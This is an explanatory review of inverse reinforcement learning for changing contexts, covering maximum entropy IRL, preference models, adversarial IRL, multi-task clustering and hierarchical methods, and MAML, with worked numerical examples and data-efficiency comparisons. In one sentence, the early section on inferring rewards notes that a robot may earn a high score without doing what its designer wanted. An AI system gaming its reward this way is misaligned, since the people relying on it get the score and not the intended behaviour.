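# Meta-learning and multi-task inverse reinforcement learning: how reward learners handle changing contexts and why they need much data

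## Learning rewards from behaviour when the context changes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve by searching for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. A reward function scores states or actions by how desirable they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The basic methods assume that all the behaviour serves one reward. Multi-task and meta-learning methods instead handle several people who want different things, or one person whose wishes seem to shift with the circumstances, and try to reuse what they learn from one case in the next.

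The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in some state (for example, the positions of a robot's arm and the objects around it) and takes an action. The environment's dynamics then determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded while someone performs the task. Reinforcement learning can look for a good policy when given a reward function, whereas IRL is given demonstrations instead of a reward function.

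### Why infer a reward

People find rewards hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, in which a driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. If each of these is a numerical feature of the state, a simple reward function is the weighted sum $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. They reported that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about robots that clean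 a table or scramble an egg, where the reward must be a function of sensor readings. A designer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the aim, but the robot may then earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

One could also skip the reward and copy the expert's policy by fitting a function from states to actions. Abbeel and Ng noted that blindly repeating an expert's trajectory fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. A driver makes the same trade-offs on each trip but with different steering movements. Abbeel and Ng considered reinforcement learning to be founded on the presupposition that a reward describes a task more compactly and portably than a policy does. Whether a particular inferred reward carries over to a new environment still has to be tested.

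Their own algorithm did not promise to recover the reward at all. It looks for a policy whose accumulated features match the expert's, since two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations suffice for this:

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ the tolerated shortfall in total reward, $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a shortfall of one tenth of the largest possible total and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee and a poor estimate of what a typical problem needs. Still, the required number grows slightly faster than the number of features,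 and the formula covers only one task, with features the designer has already chosen.

### From rewards to behaviour

Inferring a reward requires some account of how rewards give rise to behaviour. The demonstrator may make mistakes, and many rewards fit the same demonstrations (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

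$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely. A trajectory is about 2.7 times as likely as another if its total is higher by 1, and about 7.4 times as likely if its total is higher by 2. A pointless detour is therefore unlikely but still possible, so a single mistake by the demonstrator does not rule out an otherwise good hypothesis about the reward.

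Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is named for the one Ziebart and colleagues chose, the distribution with the greatest entropy, which favours some trajectories over others only as far as matching those totals requires. Fitting the weights then amounts to making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each adjustment is proportional to the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and those expected under the current model. If drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Learning stops when the expected totals match the demonstrated ones.

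The formula holds for environments in which each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities. Later work moved to a variant called maximum causal entropy, in which a choice may depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this variant the most popular formulation of IRL.

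Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. After fitting the weights on roughly 1,850 trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model. The goal changed with each trip's destination, but Ziebart and colleagues gave the model the destination and assumed that drivers weigh speed, turns and road types the same way wherever they are going. They could therefore fit one set of weights to all the training trips. Much of the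 difficulty of multi-task IRL comes from cases where the learner knows neither the destination nor whether everyone shares the same weights.

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence. A person who could never steer a robot with dozens of joints may still recognise which of two movements is better, and a question that asks for such a choice is a preference query. The standard model of the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

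$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R(A))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R(A) - R(B)))}$$

This has the same form as the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. If the two options have equal rewards, the person picks each half of the time. A reward difference of 1 in favour of $A$ gives a 73% chance of choosing $A$, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change them. The unit of reward is defined only by these percentages, so two options are one unit apart if people choose the better one about 73% of the time.

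Christiano and colleagues applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. Raters compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a neural network learned a reward whose sum over each clip predicted their choices. The training objective assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better, whereas the plain formula's error rate shrinks towards zero. With this correction, the predicted error rate never falls below 5%, and a difference of 1 in summed reward gives a 71% chance of choosing the better clip instead of 73%. Raters took three to five seconds over a typical query and answered several hundred to several thousand per task, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours. That is a modest amount of time for teaching a single behaviour, but a lot to ask of every user for every new circumstance.

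*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still uses this logistic model, with annotators judging which of two trajectories of an autonomous vehicle is more ethically appropriate. But the model treats errors as noise around a stable reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, cautions that the learner does not know the type or degree of a teacher's irrationality or systematic bias, which could lead to poor inferences.

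### Adversarial training, and a test of transfer

The denominator has only two terms when comparing two clips, but for trajectories $Z$ sums over everything the environment allows, which cannot be computed in a large or continuous state space. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) turned adversarial IRL into a practical algorithm, which avoids the sum by training a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy generates trajectories. The classifier receives a mix of steps from these trajectories and the expert's, and estimates the probability that a given step is the expert's as $D(s,a) = \exp(f(s,a)) / (\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a|s))$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of the action under the current policy and $f$ is a learned function. Since the classifier can adjust only $f$, training it raises $f$ on steps more typical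 of the expert and lowers it on steps more typical of the policy. The policy then trains on the signal $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$, so $f$ acts as the reward and the second term encourages variety in the actions. The two take turns training until the classifier does no better than chance. In this simple form, $f$ ends up as the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is little more than a restatement of the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into $f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, so that $h$ can capture each state's value in the training environment and leave $g$ as the reward. They proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, given a further condition on how its states connect.

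Fu and colleagues could then test whether an inferred reward still works after a change that makes a copied policy fail. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall on the left, but at test time the only way past was on the right. The policy copied from the expert kept to the old, blocked path, as did policies trained on rewards that depended on actions as well as states. Only policies trained with the state-only form of adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The copied policy failed to move forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on the inferred state-only reward crawled along on the hind legs and scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. Inferring a reward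 was not always enough, since policies trained on rewards from an older adversarial method, which compares whole trajectories, scored around −44.

### Two meanings of context

In the maze and ant examples, the environment changes but the goal stays the same. The problem is more complicated when the desired behaviour itself changes. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that may pass straight over the stove to reach the counter while the stove is off. The robot should keep some distance when the stove begins to heat up, and more when it is on high. If all the demonstrations come from a kitchen with a cold stove, the short path over the stove will earn a high inferred reward, and nothing in the data would lower that reward when the stove is on.

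Researchers call whatever makes this difference the context, but they use the word in two senses. In the first, the context is a hidden label for the task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, write the reward as $r(s,a,m)$, where $m$ is a context variable that could represent the position of the goal in a navigation problem. Suppose one person wants a robot to go to the door and another wants it to go to the window. The state looks the same in both cases and no sensor measures $m$, so the learner has to infer it from a demonstration. For simplicity, Yu and colleagues assume that the possible states, the actions and the dynamics are the same for every value of $m$, so only the reward differs.

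In the other usage, context is a visible property of the situation, such as the heat of a stove. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe the state in each of their simulated tabletop tasks with 23 numbers. Twelve give the position and orientation of the robot's hand, nine give the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two give contextual readings such as the stove's heat and the fullness of a cup. In principle, a single function of the state, $R(s)$, can cover every case, because it can score closeness to the stove as harmless when the heat reading is zero and as bad when the reading is high. The robot needs no new demonstration to find out which context it is in, but at the start it does not know which of the 23 numbers matter or how they alter the reward.

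The two kinds of context call for different data. If the label is hidden, a thousand demonstrations from one person may not be enough to infer what the next person wants, though a single demonstration from that next person may be. If the context is visible, the learner needs examples that cover its range. Demonstrations around a cold stove and a very hot one don't determine what to do around a warm one, unless the model assumes something about how heat affects the reward. Whether a context is hidden or visible depends partly on the sensors. Without a heat reading, the stove's heat becomes a hidden label, because people then want different things in states that look identical to the robot. A problem can also involve both kinds of context. One cook may be more cautious than another, which the robot cannot see, while both stay further away from a hotter stove.

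Forsey-Smerek and colleagues object that traditional methods treat the hot kitchen and the cold one as separate tasks with separate rewards. They argue that the cook prefers safety to efficiency in both, and that the heat changes only how much the distance to the stove matters, which they call the saliency of that feature. Methods that learn across tasks may pick up such effects, but only implicitly, spread through the learned parameters, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say this is why those methods need so much data. They instead represent the effect of context on each feature explicitly, in its own part of the model, called a "calibrated feature". Their objection is plausible for the stove example, but it is weaker against a method like that of Yu and colleagues, whose context variable can represent an unstated goal. Measuring the temperature would not reveal whether someone wants the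 door or the window.

### Learning across tasks, and what it costs

In this field, a task is a problem with its own reward function. Serving coffee to two people counts as two tasks if one of them minds spills more than the other. Multi-task IRL learns the rewards of several tasks together so that they share information. Meta-IRL trains on many tasks so that it can infer the reward of a new one from a few demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two by their aim in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses its training tasks only to get faster at learning other tasks, not to find good rewards for the training tasks themselves. Learning from the many tasks is called meta-training, and adapting to a new task is called meta-test.

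Learning from related tasks is useful because demonstrations are hard to collect. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens doors, for which it is impractical to record demonstrations with every type of door knob. A flexible model such as a neural network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, most of which are wrong for the next door. But related tasks have a good deal in common. A robot that moves around a home may receive a different instruction every hour, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. A learner that has learned this from other tasks has far fewer rewards to choose between. This depends on the new task resembling the old ones, and Xu and colleagues assume, as is standard in meta-learning, that both come from the same distribution.

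Claims about efficiency in this literature can refer to either of two amounts of data. New-task data are the demonstrations or answers that a user has to supply before the robot does what that user wants. Prior data are everything the method used on other tasks beforehand. Yu and colleagues report that their method infers a new reward from a single demonstration, which counts only the new-task data. By then the method has already trained on a collection of demonstrations of related tasks. These demonstrations need no task labels, whereas the method of Xu and colleagues requires demonstrations already sorted by task, so equal amounts of prior data may take different amounts of work to prepare. The experiments of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also have these two stages. In the first experiment, each method received 100 queries for learning a representation and then further queries for learning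 each test reward on top of it.

Meta-learning reduces the total number of demonstrations only if enough new tasks follow. Suppose meta-training uses 10 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks, each new task then needs one, and a learner starting from scratch needs 50 per task. After 20 new tasks, the meta-learner has used 1,020 demonstrations and the other learner 1,000. From the 21st task onwards, the meta-learner has used fewer in total. A company with thousands of robots in different homes would pass that point almost at once, but a laboratory with only three tasks would need fewer demonstrations if it started from scratch each time.

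Who supplies the data also matters. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task in their standard benchmarks. They generated these with a policy trained on the true reward, so another 50 would have required only more computing time. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also used simulated users for their main comparisons, then ran a separate study with 12 people. A developer who does not already have the true rewards of the training tasks cannot generate expert behaviour this way, so people must provide the prior data too.

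## Grouping demonstrations and sharing a prior over rewards

The earliest multi-task methods dealt with hidden context in two ways. Some treated the context as membership of a group whose members all have the same reward. Others gave each task its own reward but assumed that all the rewards come from a common distribution, which the learner estimates as it learns the tasks. Two research teams published these ideas independently in 2011.

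### Sorting demonstrations into groups

A driver may go carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. If the driver labelled each trip, a learner could run ordinary IRL on each label separately. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) considers the case without labels, where the learner has to infer both the groups and the rewards, and each depends on the other. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for problems with missing data. The method starts with random rewards and alternates between two steps.

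The user chooses the number of groups, $K$. Group $j$ has reward weights $\theta_j$ and accounts for a share $\rho_j$ of the demonstrations. In the expectation step, the learner computes the probability that demonstration $\xi_i$ belongs to group $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \, P(\xi_i \mid \theta_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \, P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k)}$$

The likelihood $P(\xi_i \mid \theta_j)$ is the product of the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, where an action is more probable if it leads to more future reward under $\theta_j$. Suppose a demonstration has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first group's reward and 0.005 under the second's, and the two groups are equally common. Multiplying each likelihood by its group's share, 0.5, gives 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.0125. The demonstration therefore belongs to the first group with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability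 0.2. If the second group were four times as common as the first, both probabilities would be 0.5.

In the maximisation step, the learner refits each group's reward to all the demonstrations, weighted by their membership in that group. The demonstration above counts as 0.8 of a demonstration for one group and 0.2 for the other. The learner also sets each group's share to the average membership in that group. The new rewards change the likelihoods, so the learner returns to the expectation step.

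A long demonstration usually ends up almost entirely in one group, because the probabilities of its actions multiply. If each action is 10% more probable under one group's reward than under the other's, a demonstration of 50 actions is 117 times as likely under that reward. If the two groups are equally common, the demonstration then belongs to that group with a probability above 99%.

The learner can also use the groups to estimate a new person's reward. It averages the groups' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the new demonstration belongs to that group, so the example above gives $0.8R_1 + 0.2R_2$. A policy that maximises this average has the highest expected reward given the uncertainty about the group. But the procedure cannot add a group for a new person, so someone who resembles nobody in the training data gets a blend of other people's rewards.

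Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. Five demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles on the way to the goal, and seven came from an expert who ignored them. They allowed five groups, and EM produced two distinct policies and three copies. It grouped the clear demonstrations correctly and split the ambiguous ones between groups. For example, one path that fitted both experts had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider.

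In a highway simulation, one person imitated four kinds of driver, who either sought or avoided collisions and either avoided going off-road or did not mind it. The researchers allowed six groups and tested the learner on a new trajectory from a driver who avoided collisions but did not mind going off-road. The grouped learner earned more reward than one that used only the new trajectory and one that treated all the data as a single driver's. Beating the single-driver learner was easy, since no single reward can describe both drivers who seek collisions and drivers who avoid them. The improvement over the learner that used only the new trajectory is better evidence that old demonstrations can help with a new one, although the test covered only one of the four drivers.

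### When the number of groups is unknown

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies having to specify the number of groups as the main limitation of EM clustering. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, had already removed this requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior over groupings that sets no limit on the number of groups. Before a demonstration's actions are considered, its chance of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and its chance of starting a new one is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. If nine other demonstrations form groups of six and three, and $\alpha = 1$, the demonstration has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The likelihood of its actions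 under each reward then shifts these chances towards the rewards that explain the demonstration best.

Choi and Kim used a sampling algorithm that repeatedly proposes new group memberships and rewards, and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit. It produces a collection of plausible groupings, whereas EM produces only one. A new demonstration can also receive a reward that belongs to none of the existing groups.

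Choi and Kim first tested this on random 8 × 8 gridworlds with three reward functions and 40-step demonstrations. With few demonstrations per reward, neither their method nor EM did much better than running IRL separately on each trajectory, because neither could tell the groups apart. With more demonstrations, both did better than separate IRL, and Choi and Kim's method did better than EM whether EM had three, six or nine groups. They then simulated three drivers on a three-lane highway, with six features for collisions, lane and speed. The table shows how much reward is lost by following the inferred reward function instead of the true one, so lower is better.

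| Method | Average number of groups found | Loss on training demonstrations | Loss on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each demonstration | none | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of groups. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often put different drivers together, and its loss was almost nine times the loss without grouping. This is negative transfer, in which training on other tasks makes performance worse than training on the new task alone. Spare groups reduced the loss, perhaps because EM could then leave some of them as copies, as it did in the puddle grid. Even with the correct $K$, EM can settle on a poor grouping that no small adjustment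 improves, and Choi and Kim attributed its erratic gridworld results to this.

In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) give EM a better starting point by first clustering the demonstrations by their features. They proved that this start is already near-optimal if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently distinct, and it helped EM avoid poor solutions in their experiment. Newer neural methods still have difficulty with overlapping behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing methods cluster the demonstrations worse when trajectories are hard to separate or the number of groups is wrong, and learn worse rewards as a result.

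EM as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran it also takes a lot of computation, because it solves a full IRL problem for every group in every iteration. Choi and Kim's sampler avoids this and converged much faster in their gridworld. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) also uses EM but can add new groups, and it regroups the demonstrations before fully solving each IRL problem.

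In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) combined the maximum-entropy model with a grouping method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, and added a term that favours using few groups. They had watched workers at a farm sort onions, sometimes by picking up and inspecting single onions and sometimes by rolling several to see more of their surface. They reproduced both techniques with a simulated robot arm. Their method had a lower error than Choi and Kim's, while EM did much worse than both and seemed to get stuck on incorrect rewards. Sixty-four demonstrations were enough for a very low error, although a few runs found only one group.

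The difference in the sorting itself was small. Out of 12 blemished onions, the expert removed four by inspection and eight by rolling. With the new method's rewards, the robot removed three by inspection and six by rolling, compared with two and five using Choi and Kim's rewards and three and five using EM's. A difference of one or two onions is weak evidence that a better reward estimate leads to better sorting.

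### Learning the distribution that rewards come from

Grouping is a strong assumption when people differ by degrees. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, instead gave each demonstration its own reward and learned how the rewards vary across tasks. In outline, their model has three levels:

$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad R_m \sim \psi, \qquad d_m \sim P(\cdot \mid R_m)$$

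Here $d_m$ is the demonstration of task $m$, $R_m$ is its reward, and $\psi$ is the distribution that the tasks' rewards come from. The learner starts with a broad belief about $\psi$, the hyperprior $\eta$. Each demonstration updates the learner's beliefs about that task's reward and about $\psi$, and the updated belief about $\psi$ provides the prior for the other tasks. If demonstrations in twenty homes imply a similar penalty for hitting furniture but very different destinations, the learner becomes confident about the penalty but stays unsure about the destination. The model also estimates how reliably each demonstrator chooses good actions.

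In an experiment on a small chain of states, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided 10 demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. Their method's advantage over copying the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks, partly because the demonstrations per task fell from ten to one, leaving an imitator very little to copy. In another experiment, they generated random problems whose rewards came from a common distribution, with a single 50-step demonstration for each. The hierarchical model lost less reward than a model that assumed one reward for all tasks. As tasks were added, its lead grew and the single-reward model slowly got worse. This supports learning a distribution over rewards instead of pooling all demonstrations under one reward, at least when the hierarchical assumption is correct.

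The method requires a lot of computation. Its simplest algorithm draws sets of rewards at random and weights them by how well they explain the data, which becomes very inefficient with longer demonstrations because almost every draw fits badly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also proposed a model that starts from policies consistent with the demonstrations and finds rewards that would make them nearly optimal. They bounded its error in terms of the number of sampled policies, so the guarantee concerns computing time and does not determine how many demonstrations are needed.

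### A baseline reward with deviations

A simpler version of the same idea gives all tasks a common baseline and penalises departures from it. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, reasoned that a person has fairly stable preferences over states and changes them as little as possible for each task. Despite the "meta" in the title, their method is a form of multi-task IRL. It looks for a baseline $r_b$ and task rewards $r_i$ that minimise

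$$\sum_i \big[L_i(r_i) + D(r_i, r_b)\big]$$

where $L_i$ is small if $r_i$ makes the demonstrations of task $i$ probable, and $D$ measures how far $r_i$ departs from the baseline. Neural networks represent the baseline and each task's reward.

Li and Burdick tested the method on path planning over ten random hilly terrains. The terrain's contribution to the reward was the same in every task, and only the goal moved. They used up to 16 tasks with up to 10 demonstrations each, and measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards. Sharing a baseline improved accuracy considerably, but the results depended on how departures from it were penalized. The Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones, gave the best average result, while an entropy-based penalty did very badly. A likely reason is that each task's reward includes a large bonus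 at the goal that the baseline lacks, and the Huber loss penalizes one large departure much less than a squared penalty does. For a departure of 10, the Huber loss is 9.5, whereas half the squared difference is 50. The test also favours the method because the terrain fits the assumption of a common baseline exactly.

Their application to real people is harder to judge. In six experiments, patients with spinal cord injuries leaned in the directions a physician called out, with and without electrical stimulation, while a force plate recorded their centre of pressure. The model had 80,000 states. The correlations between the inferred rewards and the "ideal" rewards for the instructed directions ranged from about −0.39 to 0.50, and many were negative. Li and Burdick took the variation to reflect how well the patients could follow different instructions. Poor reward estimates could also explain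 it, and there was no independent measure of the patients' rewards to check against.

### One demonstration in a gridworld

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the advantages of a shared prior without the cost of Bayesian sampling. Their method assumes that each demonstration carries a task label and that most tasks' reward weights lie close to the mean, $\bar\theta$. For each task, it maximises

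$$\sum_{j} \log P\big(\xi_i^{(j)} \mid \theta_i\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is higher for weights that make the task's demonstrations more probable, and the penalty pulls the weights towards the mean, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. In effect, $\bar\theta$ is the centre of a bell-shaped prior, and the learner re-estimates it as the tasks' weights change. Unlike the full hierarchical model, this version does not learn that some weights vary more than others, so it applies the same $\lambda$ to a reward for gold that differs from task to task and a negative reward for lava that never changes.

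The main test was a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, in which a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. Three reward functions agreed about dirt, grass and lava, but one valued silver but not gold, another gold but not silver, and the third both. Gleave and Habryka chose one as the target and supplied between 1 and 100 demonstrations of it, plus 1,000 of each of the others. The learner had no information about which cells shared a type, so it had to infer a reward for each cell separately.

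With two target demonstrations, the multi-task method produced a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in its best run it needed only one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations in its best run, and several runs still ended with negative total reward after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations into one task worked for the reward that valued both metals, because collecting both is nearly optimal there, but it never earned a positive total for the other two rewards. Every method failed on those two rewards without target demonstrations, so the one or two target demonstrations supplied information that the other tasks did not.

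The result depends on $\lambda$. Gleave and Habryka tried values from 0.01 to 1 and used 0.1, which had the highest average and the least variation between runs. With few demonstrations, results varied widely at both ends of the range, though all the settings were near-optimal by 20 demonstrations. A user with a single demonstration could not compare settings this way on the new task. The saving also does not count the 2,000 demonstrations of the other two rewards. If they are included and separate learning needs 50 demonstrations per task, the method would use fewer in total only from the 42nd new task onwards. Gleave and Habryka did not report whether fewer prior demonstrations would have sufficed.

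### The difficulties in continuous control

The gridworld method needs known dynamics and either a small number of states or suitable features. For robotics, Gleave and Habryka used adversarial IRL, which represents the reward with a neural network. Penalising distance between networks' parameters makes less sense here, because a small change in one parameter can alter the reward greatly, while a large change in another may barely affect it. They therefore used gradient-based meta-learning to train a shared starting point for the network.

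They tested it on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each hill. One flag was worth 100 points and the other was worth -100. In the easier version, the good flag was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Ordinary adversarial IRL could solve this from one demonstration, so meta-learning had little to improve. In the harder version, one task rewarded the blue flag and the other rewarded the red, and the flags could swap sides between episodes. Ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution even after 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, since it depends on adversarial IRL making progress on each training task.

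The flags' positions were part of the state, so a fixed reward such as "reach the blue flag" would have worked for both sides. The context was visible, but good behaviour took two very different forms. Gleave and Habryka concluded that adversarial IRL performs well only when the optimal policy has a single mode (one main way of behaving). They suspected the cause was a problem known from other adversarial training, in which a generator covers only some of the variety in its data. One simple control problem is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but it shows that multi-task learning cannot fix an IRL method that fails on the individual tasks.

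They also found that the inferred reward often worked only with the policy trained alongside it. When they trained a new policy on that reward, training failed from most random starting points, even if the original policy had done well. This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. However, the ant experiment by Fu and colleagues had shown that such retraining can work when the ant's body is changed.

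### How much the tasks share

Gleave and Habryka criticised the clustering methods of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and of Choi and Kim for reducing multi-task IRL to several single-task problems, which leaves similarities between rewards unused. Arora and colleagues described both methods the same way and accepted that the description applied to their own. It fairly describes what happens between groups. Both experts in the puddle grid wanted to reach the goal, but EM had to learn the goal's value separately for each group, from five demonstrations in one and seven in the other. Soft membership changes this very little. A demonstration with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 affects both rewards because the learner is unsure which group it belongs to, but it affects only one once the learner is sure. Choi and Kim's groups do share a prior, but the user sets its mean and spread in advance, so one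 group's demonstrations don't affect the reward learned for another.

Clustering still allows sharing between people in the same group, because all of the group's demonstrations are used to learn one reward. If a hundred people have the same preferences, the reward estimate for the hundredth benefits from the other 99 people's demonstrations. The highway results of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show the same benefit for a new trajectory.

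The criticism does not apply to the methods of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, Li and Burdick, or Gleave and Habryka, which let every task influence the common distribution or baseline. These methods are weaker when people fall into distinct groups. If half of them give puddles a weight of −10 and the other half 0, the mean is −5, which describes nobody, and a strong pull towards it makes the estimates for both groups worse. Clustering would handle that case better. Some later methods fall between the two approaches. For example, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by its own mixture of shared patterns.

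Both clustering methods have difficulty when the context changes halfway through a task, because they assume a single reward throughout each trajectory, as Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*. If a stove heats up while a cook is working, one group label has to cover both the cold and the hot part of the trajectory. Adding temperature as a feature does not solve this when the reward is a weighted sum, because temperature then raises or lowers the total without changing how much distance from the stove matters. The designer would have to know about the interaction beforehand and supply a feature such as temperature multiplied by closeness.

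## Learning a starting point that adapts in a few gradient steps

Gradient-based meta-learning shares information between tasks through a common starting point, which it evaluates by the rewards learned from it after a little further training. It doesn't penalize the distance between the tasks' parameters, a penalty that suits neural networks poorly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed the best-known version in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML). It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits the data.

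### Training for the result of a step

MAML splits each training task's data into two parts. Starting from shared parameters $\theta$, it takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the first part, which gives adapted parameters $\phi_i$ for task $i$. It then measures the loss of $\phi_i$ on the second part and changes $\theta$ to make the sum of these losses smaller:

$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{tr}}(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i)$$

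The adapted parameters serve only to score $\theta$, and the next round starts from the updated $\theta$. On a new task, the user's few examples replace the first part, and one or more gradient steps from $\theta$ produce the finished model.

An example with two tasks and a single parameter $x$ shows how this differs from ordinary joint training. The first task's loss is $0.5x^2$, which is lowest at $x=0$, and the second's is $2(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x=1$. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and gives $x=0.8$, closer to the second task's optimum because an error of the same size produces four times the loss there. With a step size of 0.2, one gradient step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the optimum in the first task and four fifths in the second. MAML accounts for this by minimising the sum of the losses after the step, $0.32x^2 + 0.08(x-1)^2$, which gives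 $x=0.2$.

| Starting point | Summed loss before the step | First task moves to | Second task moves to | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.208 |
| Meta-learning, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.064 |

The meta-learned start lies close to the task that adapts slowly, since one gradient step can cover the distance to the other task. Before adaptation, it is a much worse model than the joint one. Its advantage after adaptation also depends on taking few steps, because after ten steps the summed loss is below 0.004 from either start.

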